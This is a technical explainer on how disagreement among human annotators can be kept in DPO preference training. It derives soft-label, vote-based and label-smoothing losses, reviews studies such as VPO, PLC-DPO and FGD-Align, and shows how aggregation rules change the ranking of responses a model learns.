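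People can also differ individually rather than by group. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *From Social to Individuals*, argue that error tables are too coarse for preferences because they treat a dissenter as someone who sometimes votes for the reverse of the common ranking, whereas someone who likes short answers, for example, doesn't hold the opposite view on everything. Their model starts with basic scores shared by everyone, adds personal deviations for the few people who need them, and separately estimates any habit of clicking one side. Like the Bradley-Terry variants, it needs many more comparisons per item than a preference dataset usually has, unless it can predict scores from features of the responses.

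Before trusting a reliability score, a developer can check whether the annotator's disagreements follow a pattern. In the example, the two annotators who prefer short answers match the estimated verdict on all 70 uncontested pairs and on none of the 30 that depend on length. A careless annotator with the same overall score of 0.70 would be wrong on about 30% of the pairs in each group.

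## Training on the split of votes instead of a single label

RGPO lowers the weight of a disputed pair but still treats one response as the winner. A developer who thinks both sides of a vote are worth learning from can put the vote share into the DPO loss. Each pair then has a margin at which training stops pushing the two responses further apart.

### The soft-label loss and its lowest point

Let $p$ be the share of annotators who prefer response A to response B, and let $z$ be the margin with A in the chosen position. The soft-label loss is

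$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -p \log \sigma(z) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-z).$$

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, and the second is the same loss with the two responses swapped. To find the lowest point, take the derivative with respect to $z$:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}}{dz} = -p\,[1-\sigma(z)] + (1-p)\,\sigma(z) = \sigma(z) - p.$$

This is zero when $\sigma(z) = p$, so

$$z^* = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

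The slope is negative below $z^*$ and positive above it, so the only minimum is at $z^*$, where the model's implied preference equals the vote share. A 3–2 vote gives $z^* = \ln 1.5 = 0.41$, and a 4–1 vote gives $z^* = \ln 4 = 1.39$.

With a hard label, $p = 1$ and the slope is $\sigma(z) - 1$, which is negative at every margin, so the loss has no finite optimum. The table shows how strongly each kind of label pushes towards response A. Negative numbers mean a push towards B.

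| Margin $z$ | Hard label | Hard label, half weight | Soft label, 4–1 | Soft label, 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.18 | −0.38 |

The loss in the training log will look worse with soft labels. Its lowest possible value is 0.673 for a 3–2 pair, barely below the starting value of 0.693, and 0.500 for a 4–1 pair.

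### Why a lower weight is not a soft label

Multiplying a hard-labelled pair's loss by a positive weight $w$ changes the slope from $-\sigma(-z)$ to $-w\,\sigma(-z)$. The slope is still negative at every margin $z$, so there is still no finite margin that minimizes the loss. If a model trained on this pair alone in small steps, halving the weight would double the number of steps needed to reach any given margin, but the model would pass through the same states.

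In practice, developers stop training after a few passes through the data, so a pair with a low weight ends up with a smaller margin. The size of that margin depends on when training stops, not on how people voted.

Weights can move the optimum when similar pairs have opposite labels. Suppose 100 pairs each compare a long answer with a short one, the model can't tell the pairs apart, and the label favours the long answer in 68 of them. The loss is lowest when their shared margin in favour of the long answer is $\ln(68/32) = 0.75$. Halving the weight of all 100 pairs doesn't change this margin, but halving only the weight of the 32 pairs that favour the short answer raises it to 1.45.

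### What a 60 percent target does to the model's answers

Because the margin includes the factor $\beta$, reaching $z^*$ multiplies the reference model's odds of response A over response B by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. A soft label of $p = 0.6$ therefore does not train the model to write response A 60 percent of the time.

| Vote split | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
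| 3–2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 4–1 | 4 | 16 | about 1 million |

At $\beta = 0.1$, a narrow majority such as 60–40 still multiplies the odds of its response by about 58 relative to the reference model. Spread over 400 tokens, that is a shift of only about 1 percent per token. A developer who wants the model's answers to vary roughly as the votes did would need a $\beta$ near 1, which would also keep the model close to the reference on every other pair.

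### One training row per vote

The simplest way to use a vote split requires no change to the loss. The developer writes one record for each vote, so that a 3–2 pair becomes three records with A chosen and two with B chosen. Their losses add up to

$$-3\log\sigma(z) - 2\log\sigma(-z),$$

which is five times the soft-label loss with $p = 0.6$ and has the same lowest point. The method needs the individual votes, or at least the counts, and works with any DPO software.

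Using a separate row for each vote also has drawbacks. Five rows take five times as much computing as one, and a pair with five votes has more influence than a pair with three unless the developer corrects for it. All rows from one pair must go into either the training data or the test data, or the test will include pairs the model saw in training. A unanimous pair becomes five identical rows, and the DPO loss on it still has no finite optimum.

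Collecting only one vote per pair can also preserve disagreement, provided the annotators come from a broad pool. If 60 percent of people prefer long answers, about 60 percent of single votes on similar pairs will favour the long one, and the common margin will settle near 0.41. Majority labels from five annotators would favour the long answer on 68 percent of those pairs and move the margin to 0.77. Single votes are noisier on each pair, but across all the pairs they are closer to the population's split.

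### Label smoothing

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses the soft-label loss without votes. It assumes that every label has the same small chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong and sets $p = 1 - \varepsilon$. The optimum for every pair is then $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 0.85 when $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

Label smoothing gives DPO a finite optimum, but the optimum is the same for a 5–0 pair and a 3–2 pair. It needs only hard labels and a value for $\varepsilon$, which developers usually choose by trial and error.

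The results are mixed. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared robust DPO methods on three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4. A reward model judged cDPO's answers against ordinary DPO's on seven sets of prompts. The cDPO models won 46 percent of the comparisons on average and fell below 50 percent in 18 of 21 tests. Smoothing did better where ordinary DPO had damaged the model, as in the experiments that introduced the next method.

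### Vote-based Preference Optimization

With only a few votes, the raw share is a poor estimate of what people in general prefer. A 3–0 vote gives a share of 100 percent, although a population that divides 70 to 30 would produce such a vote about a third of the time. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, therefore start from a prior, an assumption about $p$ before anyone votes. They use a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to $c$, so neither response has an advantage at the start. After $v_1$ votes for A and $v_2$ for B, the average estimate of $p$ is

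$$\hat p = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}.$$

The formula adds $c$ imaginary votes to each side. Setting $c = 1$ treats all values of $p$ as equally likely before any votes are seen. A 3–2 vote then gives $4/7 = 0.57$, and a 5–0 vote gives $6/7 = 0.86$. Vote-based Preference Optimization (VPO) uses this estimate as the label in the soft-label loss, so the loss has a finite optimum even for unanimous pairs.

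| Label | Optimum for 3–2 | Optimum for 4–1 | Optimum for 5–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | none | none | none |
| Raw vote share | 0.41 | 1.39 | none |
| cDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| VPO, $c = 1$ | 0.29 | 0.92 | 1.79 |

A developer can choose $c$ from the data. Under this prior, the average of $(2p-1)^2$, which equals kappa in a balanced forced choice, is $1/(2c+1)$, so

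$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{\kappa} - 1\right).$$

A kappa of 0.4 gives $c = 0.75$, and a dataset with less agreement needs a larger $c$. The formula also handles ties if each one counts as half a vote for each response. A pair that every judge calls a tie then has a target of 0.5, which trains the model to keep the same odds between the two responses as the reference model.

Jae Hyeon Cho and colleagues tested the method on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which pairs comments from Reddit. They used each comment's score (upvotes minus downvotes, plus one) as its number of votes. GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained models' answers to 805 prompts with those of the SFT model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. "Adjusted" rates are corrected for answer length.

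| Training | Pythia 2.8B, raw | Pythia 2.8B, adjusted | LLaMA 7B, raw | LLaMA 7B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.92 | 55.88 | 32.66 | 24.19 |
| cDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 51.63 | 51.28 | 34.97 | 24.95 |
| cDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 49.61 | 49.83 | 52.12 | 45.21 |
| DPO with VPO | 57.05 | 56.70 | 55.42 | 49.63 |

On Pythia, VPO's advantage over DPO is smaller than the reported error of about 1.5 points in the raw rates. On LLaMA, the advantage is more than 20 points, but DPO made that model much worse than it was before preference training. Constant smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ recovered most of the loss, so about 3 to 4 points of the advantage may come from using the votes. The adjusted rate of 49.63 is no better than the SFT model's.

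The margins behaved as the derivation predicts. During training on LLaMA, the margin kept growing with DPO and levelled off with VPO.

Reddit scores are not vote splits, however. Nobody compared the two comments directly, a reader can upvote both, and a comment that more people see collects more votes. In one example, scores of 6,018 and 21 give a target of 0.996, but the gap may partly reflect how many people saw each comment. The experiment supports the loss more than it supports the formula for three to five deliberate judgments.

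### Fuzzy consensus

VPO counts a slight preference and a strong one as the same vote. The method that Pan, Yu and colleagues presented in *FGD-Align* at the 2026 AAAI conference also uses the strength of each judgment, on several criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness. It has four steps:

1. Convert each judgment to a range: 0.8 to 1 if A is clearly better, 0.6 to 0.8 if A is slightly better, 0.4 to 0.6 for a tie, and the mirror images for B.
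2. Within each criterion, rank the annotators by how close they are to a robust average of the group, and combine their ranges with weights that depend on rank.
3. Combine the criteria, giving more weight to those with higher agreement (quadratic-weighted kappa).
4. Take the centre of the final range as $p$ in the soft-label loss.

(In the printed formula for step 1, absolute-value bars around the score difference make two of the five cases impossible, so anyone reimplementing the method should remove them.)

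The ranges are meant to represent each annotator's uncertainty, but they all have the same width. Weighted averaging keeps them symmetrical, so the centre of the final range is a weighted average of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A developer could calculate that average directly and get the same target.

The strength of the votes does change the target. If annotators unanimously call A slightly better, $p$ is about 0.7 and the optimum is 0.85. If they all call it clearly better, $p$ is 0.9 and the optimum is 2.20. Suppose one annotator calls A clearly better, two call it slightly better and one calls B clearly better. A plain average gives $p = 0.6$, but FGD-Align ranks the dissenter last. Two settings control how much weight the last place gets, so the method may count the dissent or nearly ignore it.

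Pan and colleagues used MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a version of MultiPref with AI judges. They held out 200 pairs with high agreement and 200 with high disagreement from each human dataset. They report that FGD-Align beat DPO variants and other aggregation methods on preference accuracy and robustness to ambiguity.

Their measure for disputed pairs is 1 minus the average distance between the model's implied preference and 0.5, so a model that is indifferent on every disputed pair gets a perfect score. But a pair on which three of four annotators prefer A should arguably have a value near 0.75. Accuracy on the high-agreement pairs guards against a model that is indifferent everywhere, but both measures use given responses and don't test whether the model's own answers are any better.

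### Simulating disagreement when each pair has one vote

Many datasets have only one judgment per pair, often from an AI model. Developers can still create soft labels by converting scores to imaginary votes or by asking several models to judge each pair.

Jae Hyeon Cho and colleagues converted GPT-4's 1-to-10 scores for UltraFeedback into $2^{\text{score}}$ votes. Scores of 9 and 7 become 512 and 128 votes, which give a target probability of 0.80 for preferring the first response. Each extra point roughly doubles the odds, so a one-point gap implies that about two in three people prefer the higher-scoring response. A three-point gap implies about eight in nine, but nobody checked these proportions against people's actual preferences.

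On the same 805 prompts, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate over its SFT version was 53.92% with DPO and 56.90% with these targets, but its length-adjusted win rate fell from 58.12% to 56.55%. The targets also raised the win rate by 7.3 points on 500 other prompts, but those came from the training set. The model's answers were half as long as after DPO, probably because the responses with the largest score gaps were short.

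For the AI-judged version of MultiPref, Pan and colleagues asked four models from different companies to judge the pairs. The models disagreed so rarely that only 115 pairs qualified for the high-disagreement test. AI judges also may not disagree on the pairs that divide people, as Dsouza and Kovatchev found with smaller models.

A developer can check simulated splits by collecting five human votes on each of a few hundred pairs and grouping the pairs by score gap. If people choose the higher-scoring response in 60 percent of votes on pairs with a one-point gap, the target for that gap should be 0.60 rather than the simulated 0.67. The correction may differ by topic, since a one-point gap may reflect a stronger preference on a coding question than on a poem.

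### Posterior label correction

Instead of estimating how people voted, PLC-DPO uses the model in training to guess whether each label is right. Boryeong Cho and colleagues treat each pair as being in one of three hidden states. A "clean" pair has the right label, a "flip" pair has its responses the wrong way round, and a "tie" gives no clear direction. The method needs only ordinary hard labels:

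1. Train with ordinary DPO for a short warm-up.
2. For each pair, compute $u$, the number of standard deviations by which its margin is above or below a running average.
3. Turn $u$ into weights for the three states. A high $u$ favours clean, a low $u$ favours flip, and a $u$ near 0 gives ties their best chance.
4. Mix three losses by these weights: $-\log\sigma(z)$ for clean, $-\log\sigma(-z)$ for flip, and $\log(1+e^{|z|})$ for tie, which is lowest when the margin is 0.
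5. Blend the result with the ordinary DPO loss, relying more on the correction when one state has most of the weight.

If the three states start with equal weight and both of the method's temperature settings are 1, a pair one standard deviation above average gets weights of 0.79 for clean and 0.11 each for flip and tie. For a pair one standard deviation below average, the clean and flip weights swap. A pair exactly at the average gets a third for each state, and the method falls back on ordinary DPO with the original label. With equal starting weights, tie can never outweigh both other states, and a pair with ambiguous evidence gets a hard label.

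Boryeong Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with DPO in 57 combinations of model, dataset and test. PLC-DPO won 60.5 percent of comparisons on average, and the next-best method, rDPO, won 55.5 percent. The gains depend on the training data:

| Training data | Tests | PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7 | 59.6 (ROPO) |
| HH-Golden | 15 | 74.3 | 78.9 (rDPO) |
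| Nectar | 14 | 50.6 | 49.9 (RE-PO) |
| ORPO-mix | 7 | 50.2 | 49.2 (Dr.DPO) |

The method made almost no difference on the last two datasets, which the researchers describe as comparatively clean. The main judge was a reward model, and PLC-DPO's win rates were lower when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged some of the same answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. They were 61 percent instead of 77 on 80 prompts, and 57 percent instead of 61 on a sample of 200 from another test.

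An ablation also tested whether changing the labels of uncertain pairs helps more than only lowering their weight. On the four test sets that showed the clearest trend, lowering the weight alone won 53.4 percent of comparisons with DPO, and the full method won 59.0 percent. Removing the tie state reduced the full method's win rate by 1.4 points and removing the flip state reduced it by 7.4, so most of the gain came from reversing labels.

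That is useful when labeling errors are random. After the researchers flipped 20 percent of the labels, the flipped pairs had an average flip weight of 0.47, compared with 0.20 for the rest. In a separate test, they flipped labels only on hard pairs. With 5 percent flipped, the flipped pairs had an average flip weight of 0.07 and the others 0.28, so the method treated the false labels as more reliable than the true ones. The flipped pairs had the higher average only when the researchers flipped 30 percent.

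The same researchers also applied a trained model to MultiPref to see whether the tie weight follows human disagreement. The average weight was 0.081 on pairs with unanimous votes, 0.090 on divided pairs and 0.100 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. The weights rise in the right order, but they differ too little for the method to treat these pairs very differently. However, replacing 30 percent of the training pairs with pairs of equally scored responses raised PLC-DPO's margin over DPO from 8.3 to 18.5 points, so the method helps when many labels are arbitrary.

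PLC-DPO has the same weakness as the Dawid-Skene model on matters of taste. If most labels favour long answers, the model's margin will lag on the pairs where annotators chose the short one, and PLC-DPO may reverse those labels. The developer would need the annotators' votes to notice the reversals.

### A comparison of five aggregation rules with 1,095 raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test with human raters of keeping disagreement, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, which also appeared at AAAI 2026. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five items, each a prompt with a single response. The 1,761 items concerned gender. An uncensored 7-billion-parameter model wrote the responses, sometimes after being told, for example, to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy.

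Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that a response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, helpful or stereotypically biased. This produced 5,475 ratings for each quality, about 3.1 per item. Raters gave different answers in 85.3 percent of cases, including those where one person chose "agree" and another "strongly agree".

The team built five DPO datasets from the toxicity ratings and used each to train seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change in toxicity score after DPO training and an estimate of how many items remained after requiring full consensus.

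| Dataset | Contents | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 5,475 separate ratings | −0.242 |
| Average | 1,761 items, mean rating rounded to the nearest category | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 items, most common rating, ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Random selection | 1,761 items, one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | about 260 items with identical ratings | −0.039 |

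Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53 percent more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement contains meaningful information and that majority voting and consensus filtering suppress minority perspectives.

### Whether dataset size explains the ranking

Size probably explains much of the full-consensus result, because that dataset has about a seventh as many items as the majority dataset. Size is also a simple explanation for why the full set of ratings did best. The random-selection dataset is close to a one-third sample of all the ratings, with the same mix of opinions, but it did slightly worse than majority voting. If preserving varied opinions were enough, it should have done better.

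The averaged dataset has no more items than the majority one, so the number of items can't explain its result. But it uses all three ratings of each item, which cancels some of the differences between individual raters. Averaging also removes disagreement, since an item rated 1, 3 and 5 becomes a 3. Even so, the averaged dataset scored within 0.013 of the dataset that kept every rating, and the team judged the two comparable. The ranking therefore follows the number of human ratings each dataset uses more closely than the amount of disagreement it preserves.

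Majority voting is a weak rule here because three raters have five categories to choose from. Suppose raters of an item choose one category 50 percent of the time, another 30 percent and a third 20 percent. Three raters will be unanimous 16 percent of the time, about the rate in the study, and will all differ 18 percent of the time. Majority voting with random tie-breaking gives the most common category 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a single random rater. This could explain why the two datasets performed almost alike. A forced choice between two responses avoids this problem, so the result may not carry over to ordinary preference data.

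### How ratings became preference pairs

Participants rated one response at a time, so the team built the preference pairs afterwards. The supplement defines the accepted response as the one rated higher on the target quality, which for toxicity must mean the less toxic one. Ali and colleagues don't explain how they matched responses or say how many pairs each dataset contains.

Keeping every rating can produce more training pairs than reducing each response to one rating, which could affect a comparison of the two methods. If two responses have three ratings each, keeping them all allows up to nine pairs, while using one rating per response allows at most one. Many of these pairs will be ties, which DPO can't use.

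Each participant saw five randomly drawn items, so the two responses in a preference pair usually had different raters. If a strict rater called a mild insult toxic and a lenient one called a worse insult "neutral", the worse response would be labeled as chosen. Averaging over three raters reduces this error, which may be another reason it did well. A cleaner test would have the same people compare both responses, then compare training on the majority label, on one row per vote, and on soft labels, with the same number of pairs and training steps for each.

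### Scales, demographic groups and the choice of scorer

The same study tested coarser scales by merging the five-point toxicity ratings. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three (disagree, neutral and agree) and 0.198 with two, after the team dropped the neutral answers. Ali and colleagues conclude that finer scales make training more effective. But merging also removes data, because two responses rated "agree" and "strongly agree" form a pair on the five-point scale and a tie on the others. The team also acknowledges that people might answer differently if the form itself had fewer options.

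In another experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups:

| Ratings from | Compared with | Quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants | Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences are statistically significant, and none carried over to the quality the models had not trained on. They match differences in the ratings. The odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18 percent lower for men than for women. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27 percent higher for conservatives than for liberals and 44 percent higher for Black participants than for White ones. (The paper's abstract gives 27.9 percent for conservatives, but that is the figure for sensitivity.) Agreement within each group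 was low, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity.

The team also compared DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers and rewards the better ones. When trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO reduced toxicity by 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. The comparison is hard to interpret because the reward in the GRPO formula comes from human ratings, but no participant rated the new answers that GRPO samples during training. DPO reduced toxicity more, by 0.243, when trained on toxicity alone.

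GPT-4o-mini scored all of these results. Ali and colleagues checked it against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85 percent agreement. With a sample this small, the true rate could easily be 75 percent, and if most of the responses were harmless, much of the agreement could be chance. An evasive answer can also get a low toxicity score, and the team didn't score the trained models for helpfulness.

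The scorer matters most in the demographic experiment, because GPT-4o-mini applies a single standard of toxicity and emotional awareness while the participants' standards differed. A model trained on liberals' ratings may have scored higher because GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to theirs. To learn whether a model serves a group better, the team would have to ask members of that group to rate its answers.

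## How the aggregation rule changes which response the model learns to prefer

Because a model uses the same weights for every response it writes, training has to produce a single ranking of competing responses, even if annotators would rank them differently. Different rules for combining the same votes can produce different rankings, so the developer's choice of rule can determine which response ranks first.

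### Two winners from the same votes

Suppose a model can answer a question briefly (A), at medium length (B) or at great length (C). Sixty percent of annotators rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Everyone votes according to their own ranking.

| Pair | Votes | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60–40 | A |
| A and C | 60–40 | A |
| B and C | 100–0 | B |

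With majority labels, A wins both of its comparisons, so DPO puts A first. If the developer keeps every vote instead, each answer has an average share of wins against the other two:

$$\text{A: } \frac{0.6+0.6}{2} = 0.6, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.4+1}{2} = 0.7, \qquad \text{C: } \frac{0.4+0}{2} = 0.2.$$

Now B comes first. Ranking options by their average share of wins is an old voting rule called the Borda count. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, an option that beats every other one head to head is called a Condorcet winner. A is the Condorcet winner here, but it doesn't win under the Borda count.

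*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the same example, with five people choosing a favourite colour, and presents the outcome as counterintuitive. The outcome is easier to defend than it looks, because 40 percent rank A last and nobody ranks B last.

### Why a single score ranks responses by win share

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that fitting one Bradley-Terry score per response to a mixed population always produces the Borda order. The proof assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn uniformly from a finite set of responses, and a model free to give each response any score. The paper studies the effect of "hidden context", which is anything that affects the votes but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator was.

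The proof is short. Let $r_a$ be the score of response $a$ and $p(a,c)$ the share of votes that prefer $a$ to $c$. At the lowest point of the loss, its derivative with respect to each score is zero, so

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c) \quad \text{for every } a.$$

The right side is $a$'s total share of wins. Adding $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ to both sides turns the left side into $S(r_a)$, where $S(t) = \sum_c \sigma(t - r_c)$ and the sum runs over every response, including $a$. $S$ is the same increasing function for every response, so a response with a larger total share of wins must have a higher score.

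In the example, the fitted scores are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. They match none of the three votes:

| Pair | Share of votes | Preference implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A's two percentages still add up to 120 and B's to 140, as they do in the votes. The scores give the wrong percentage for each pair, but the errors cancel out in each response's total.

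*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that seems to contradict this one. They find that if a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF respects pairwise majorities and ranks a Condorcet winner first. The two results are probably compatible, because a pair's only vote is also its majority in the dataset, even if most of the population would vote the other way. In the example, if each pair got one vote, A would win both of its pairs only 36 percent of the time.

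### What DPO learns from mixed preferences

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extended the result to DPO in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They assume that annotators fall into types, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores, that data is unlimited, and that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Under these assumptions, DPO ranks responses by how often they win against a response drawn from that distribution.

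The ranking applies to $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the factor by which training changes a response's probability, so a response can rank first and still be unlikely if the reference model almost never produces it. At $\beta = 0.1$, B's lead of 0.31 means that training multiplies its odds over A by about 21, even though most annotators prefer A.

In one of their examples, a third of users score short, medium and long summaries 0, 1 and 4, another third score them 4, 1 and 0, and the rest score them 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but DPO ranks the medium summary, the compromise, first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly suggests that the loss itself can produce models that feel like "the safe average".

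The effect is very small in the summary example, however. The medium summary wins 50.3 percent of its comparisons, for a margin of 0.013. Even at $\beta = 0.1$, this margin raises its odds over the short summary by only 14 percent. B's lead in the running example is larger because everyone prefers B to C, whereas the medium summary barely beats either alternative.

### How the mix of pairs changes the winner

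Because DPO ranks a response by its wins against whatever else is in the dataset, the other responses matter. Let $w_A$, $w_B$ and $w_C$ be the shares of brief, medium and long answers in the dataset, and count a comparison between two equal answers as half a win. A's win share minus B's is

$$(0.5w_A + 0.6w_B + 0.6w_C) - (0.4w_A + 0.5w_B + w_C) = 0.1(w_A + w_B) - 0.4w_C = 0.1 - 0.5w_C.$$

The brief answer, A, ranks first if long answers make up less than a fifth of the dataset, and the medium-length answer, B, ranks first if they make up more. A developer could therefore shift the trained model from brief answers to medium ones by adding a model that writes long answers to the pool generating the responses, even if no annotator changes a preference.

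A developer may deliberately collect more comparisons of one kind or discard some afterwards, so pairs don't always come from independent draws. The table shows the result of fitting scores to every vote in datasets with different numbers of each pair.

| A–B pairs | A–C pairs | B–C pairs | Response in front | Lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | B | 0.31 |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | A | 0.12 |
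| 100 | 100 | 20 | A | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | A | 0.41 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | B | no finite optimum |

In the last two rows, one kind of pair is missing, so the comparisons no longer form a loop and the scores can fit each remaining vote exactly. All annotators agree on B–C pairs, so a developer who drops obvious pairs to save money could easily produce the third row.

With majority labels, the learned ranking is less sensitive to the proportion of each pair in the dataset. The order A, B, C satisfies all three majority labels, so the loss can approach zero only if the model ranks A above B, even if the dataset has few A–B pairs.

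Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They estimated scores for groups of respondents and calculated the Borda order of the answers under different mixes of alternatives. Changing the mix could reorder the answers to 306 of 1,519 questions (20 percent) and change the top answer for 136 (9 percent). In half of the affected cases, shifting less than 23 percent of the sampling probability was enough. These figures are only a rough guide, because survey answers are very different from chatbot responses and the scores depend on an assumed model of choice, but they suggest that the mix doesn't matter for most questions.

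### Neither order records how much people care

Shirali and colleagues want the model to maximize the average score across types. They argue that an average, weighted or not, is the only well-defined target, because Bradley-Terry votes fix each type's scores only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to all of one type's scores changes no votes, but it can change which response gives the worst-off type the highest score. They acknowledge that the choice of target is a social and political question as well as a technical one.

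Votes don't show the average score either. Suppose the 60 percent group scores A, B and C at 6, 3 and 0, and the 40 percent group scores them at 0, 6 and 3. With some randomness in the voting, A now beats B by 57 percent to 43, although the average scores are 3.6 for A, 4.2 for B and 1.2 for C. Raising the larger group's score for A from 6 to 12 would raise A's average to 7.2, far above B's, but A's vote share would rise only from 57 to 60 percent against B and stay at 62 percent against C.

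Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average scores from anonymous comparisons. They give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. The model therefore learns from their comparisons to leave the grant out, which seriously harms the few students who need it. But the researchers also warn that a model that follows the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

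### Recovering the scores from unanimous pairs

The average becomes recoverable if the developer knows the annotators' types and has one annotator of each type judge every pair. Suppose there are two equally common types. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the amounts by which they score response A above response B, and let both annotators vote independently. Then

$$P(\text{both choose A}) = \sigma(d_1)\,\sigma(d_2), \qquad P(\text{both choose B}) = \sigma(-d_1)\,\sigma(-d_2).$$

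Since $\sigma(d)/\sigma(-d) = e^d$, the first probability is $e^{d_1+d_2}$ times the second. Among the pairs on which both agree, the share that favours A is therefore

$$P(\text{A} \mid \text{unanimous}) = \frac{e^{d_1+d_2}}{1+e^{d_1+d_2}} = \sigma(d_1+d_2).$$

If the developer trains only on unanimous pairs, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of $d_1 + d_2$, the sum of the two types' score differences and twice their average. With any number of types, the margin is likewise the sum of their score differences. Shirali and colleagues multiply the margin inside the loss by the number of types, so that the loss is lowest when the margin itself equals the average.

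The developer has to discard all other pairs. A panel can reflect the sizes of different groups by including more annotators from the larger one, so the last row uses three people from the 60 percent group and two from the 40 percent group.

| A's lead over B in each annotator's scores | Pairs with a unanimous vote | Share of those that favour A |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2, −1 | 32% | 73% |
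| 4, −4 | 3.5% | 50% |
| 3, −1, −1 | 9% | 73% |
| 3, 3, 3, −6, −6 | 0.01% | 5% |

In the fourth row, A gets only 49.7 percent of single votes, so they would slightly favour B, but the unanimous pairs correctly favour A. In the last row, the unanimous pairs favour B, which has the higher average, but only about one pair in 9,000 is kept. Requiring unanimity discards the largest share of pairs where the types disagree most, which is also where it is needed.

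Shirali and colleagues prove a limit on losses that, like DPO's, depend on a pair only through the probabilities the trained and reference models assign to its two responses. With more than three types of annotator, any such loss that reliably finds the best model must ignore every pair on which annotators disagree.

The method also depends on people sometimes voting against their own preference, and doing so less often when the preference is strong. If everyone always follows their ranking, as in the first version of the example, no pair that includes A gets a unanimous vote. If annotators instead click the wrong button 5 percent of the time however strongly they feel, 95 percent of the unanimous A–B votes from the panel of five favour A, so the method returns the majority's choice.

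Shirali and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs from HH-RLHF, with three simulated types of annotator who preferred long, short and mid-length text. Ordinary DPO trained on one random type's vote per pair matched the average score on 67.4 percent of test cases, and DPO trained on unanimous votes matched it on 71.7 percent. But the simulation never had to discard a pair because it sampled new votes until all three types agreed, and real annotators can't supply endless independent votes on the same pair.

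The paper also proposes two methods that require fewer resources. The first needs only pairs of judgments known to come from the same person. It uses them to estimate how much people differ and to approximately correct the DPO loss. The second trains a separate reward model for each type, averages the scores and relabels the pairs. Both need annotator identities or types, which consensus labels don't preserve.

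### Why training on full consensus can still do badly

In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, the dataset restricted to items with identical ratings did worst of the five. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes unlimited data, because that dataset kept only about a seventh of the items.

The panels also differ, because the theorem requires an annotator of every type on each pair, while the experiment drew its raters at random from a pool. Keeping only the pairs on which randomly chosen annotators agree exaggerates the majority's lead. A panel with fixed places for both groups can favour B, as in the last row of the table. Discarding disputed pairs therefore protects a minority only if the minority is guaranteed a place on each panel, and most preference datasets don't record enough information to arrange that.

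### Distortion

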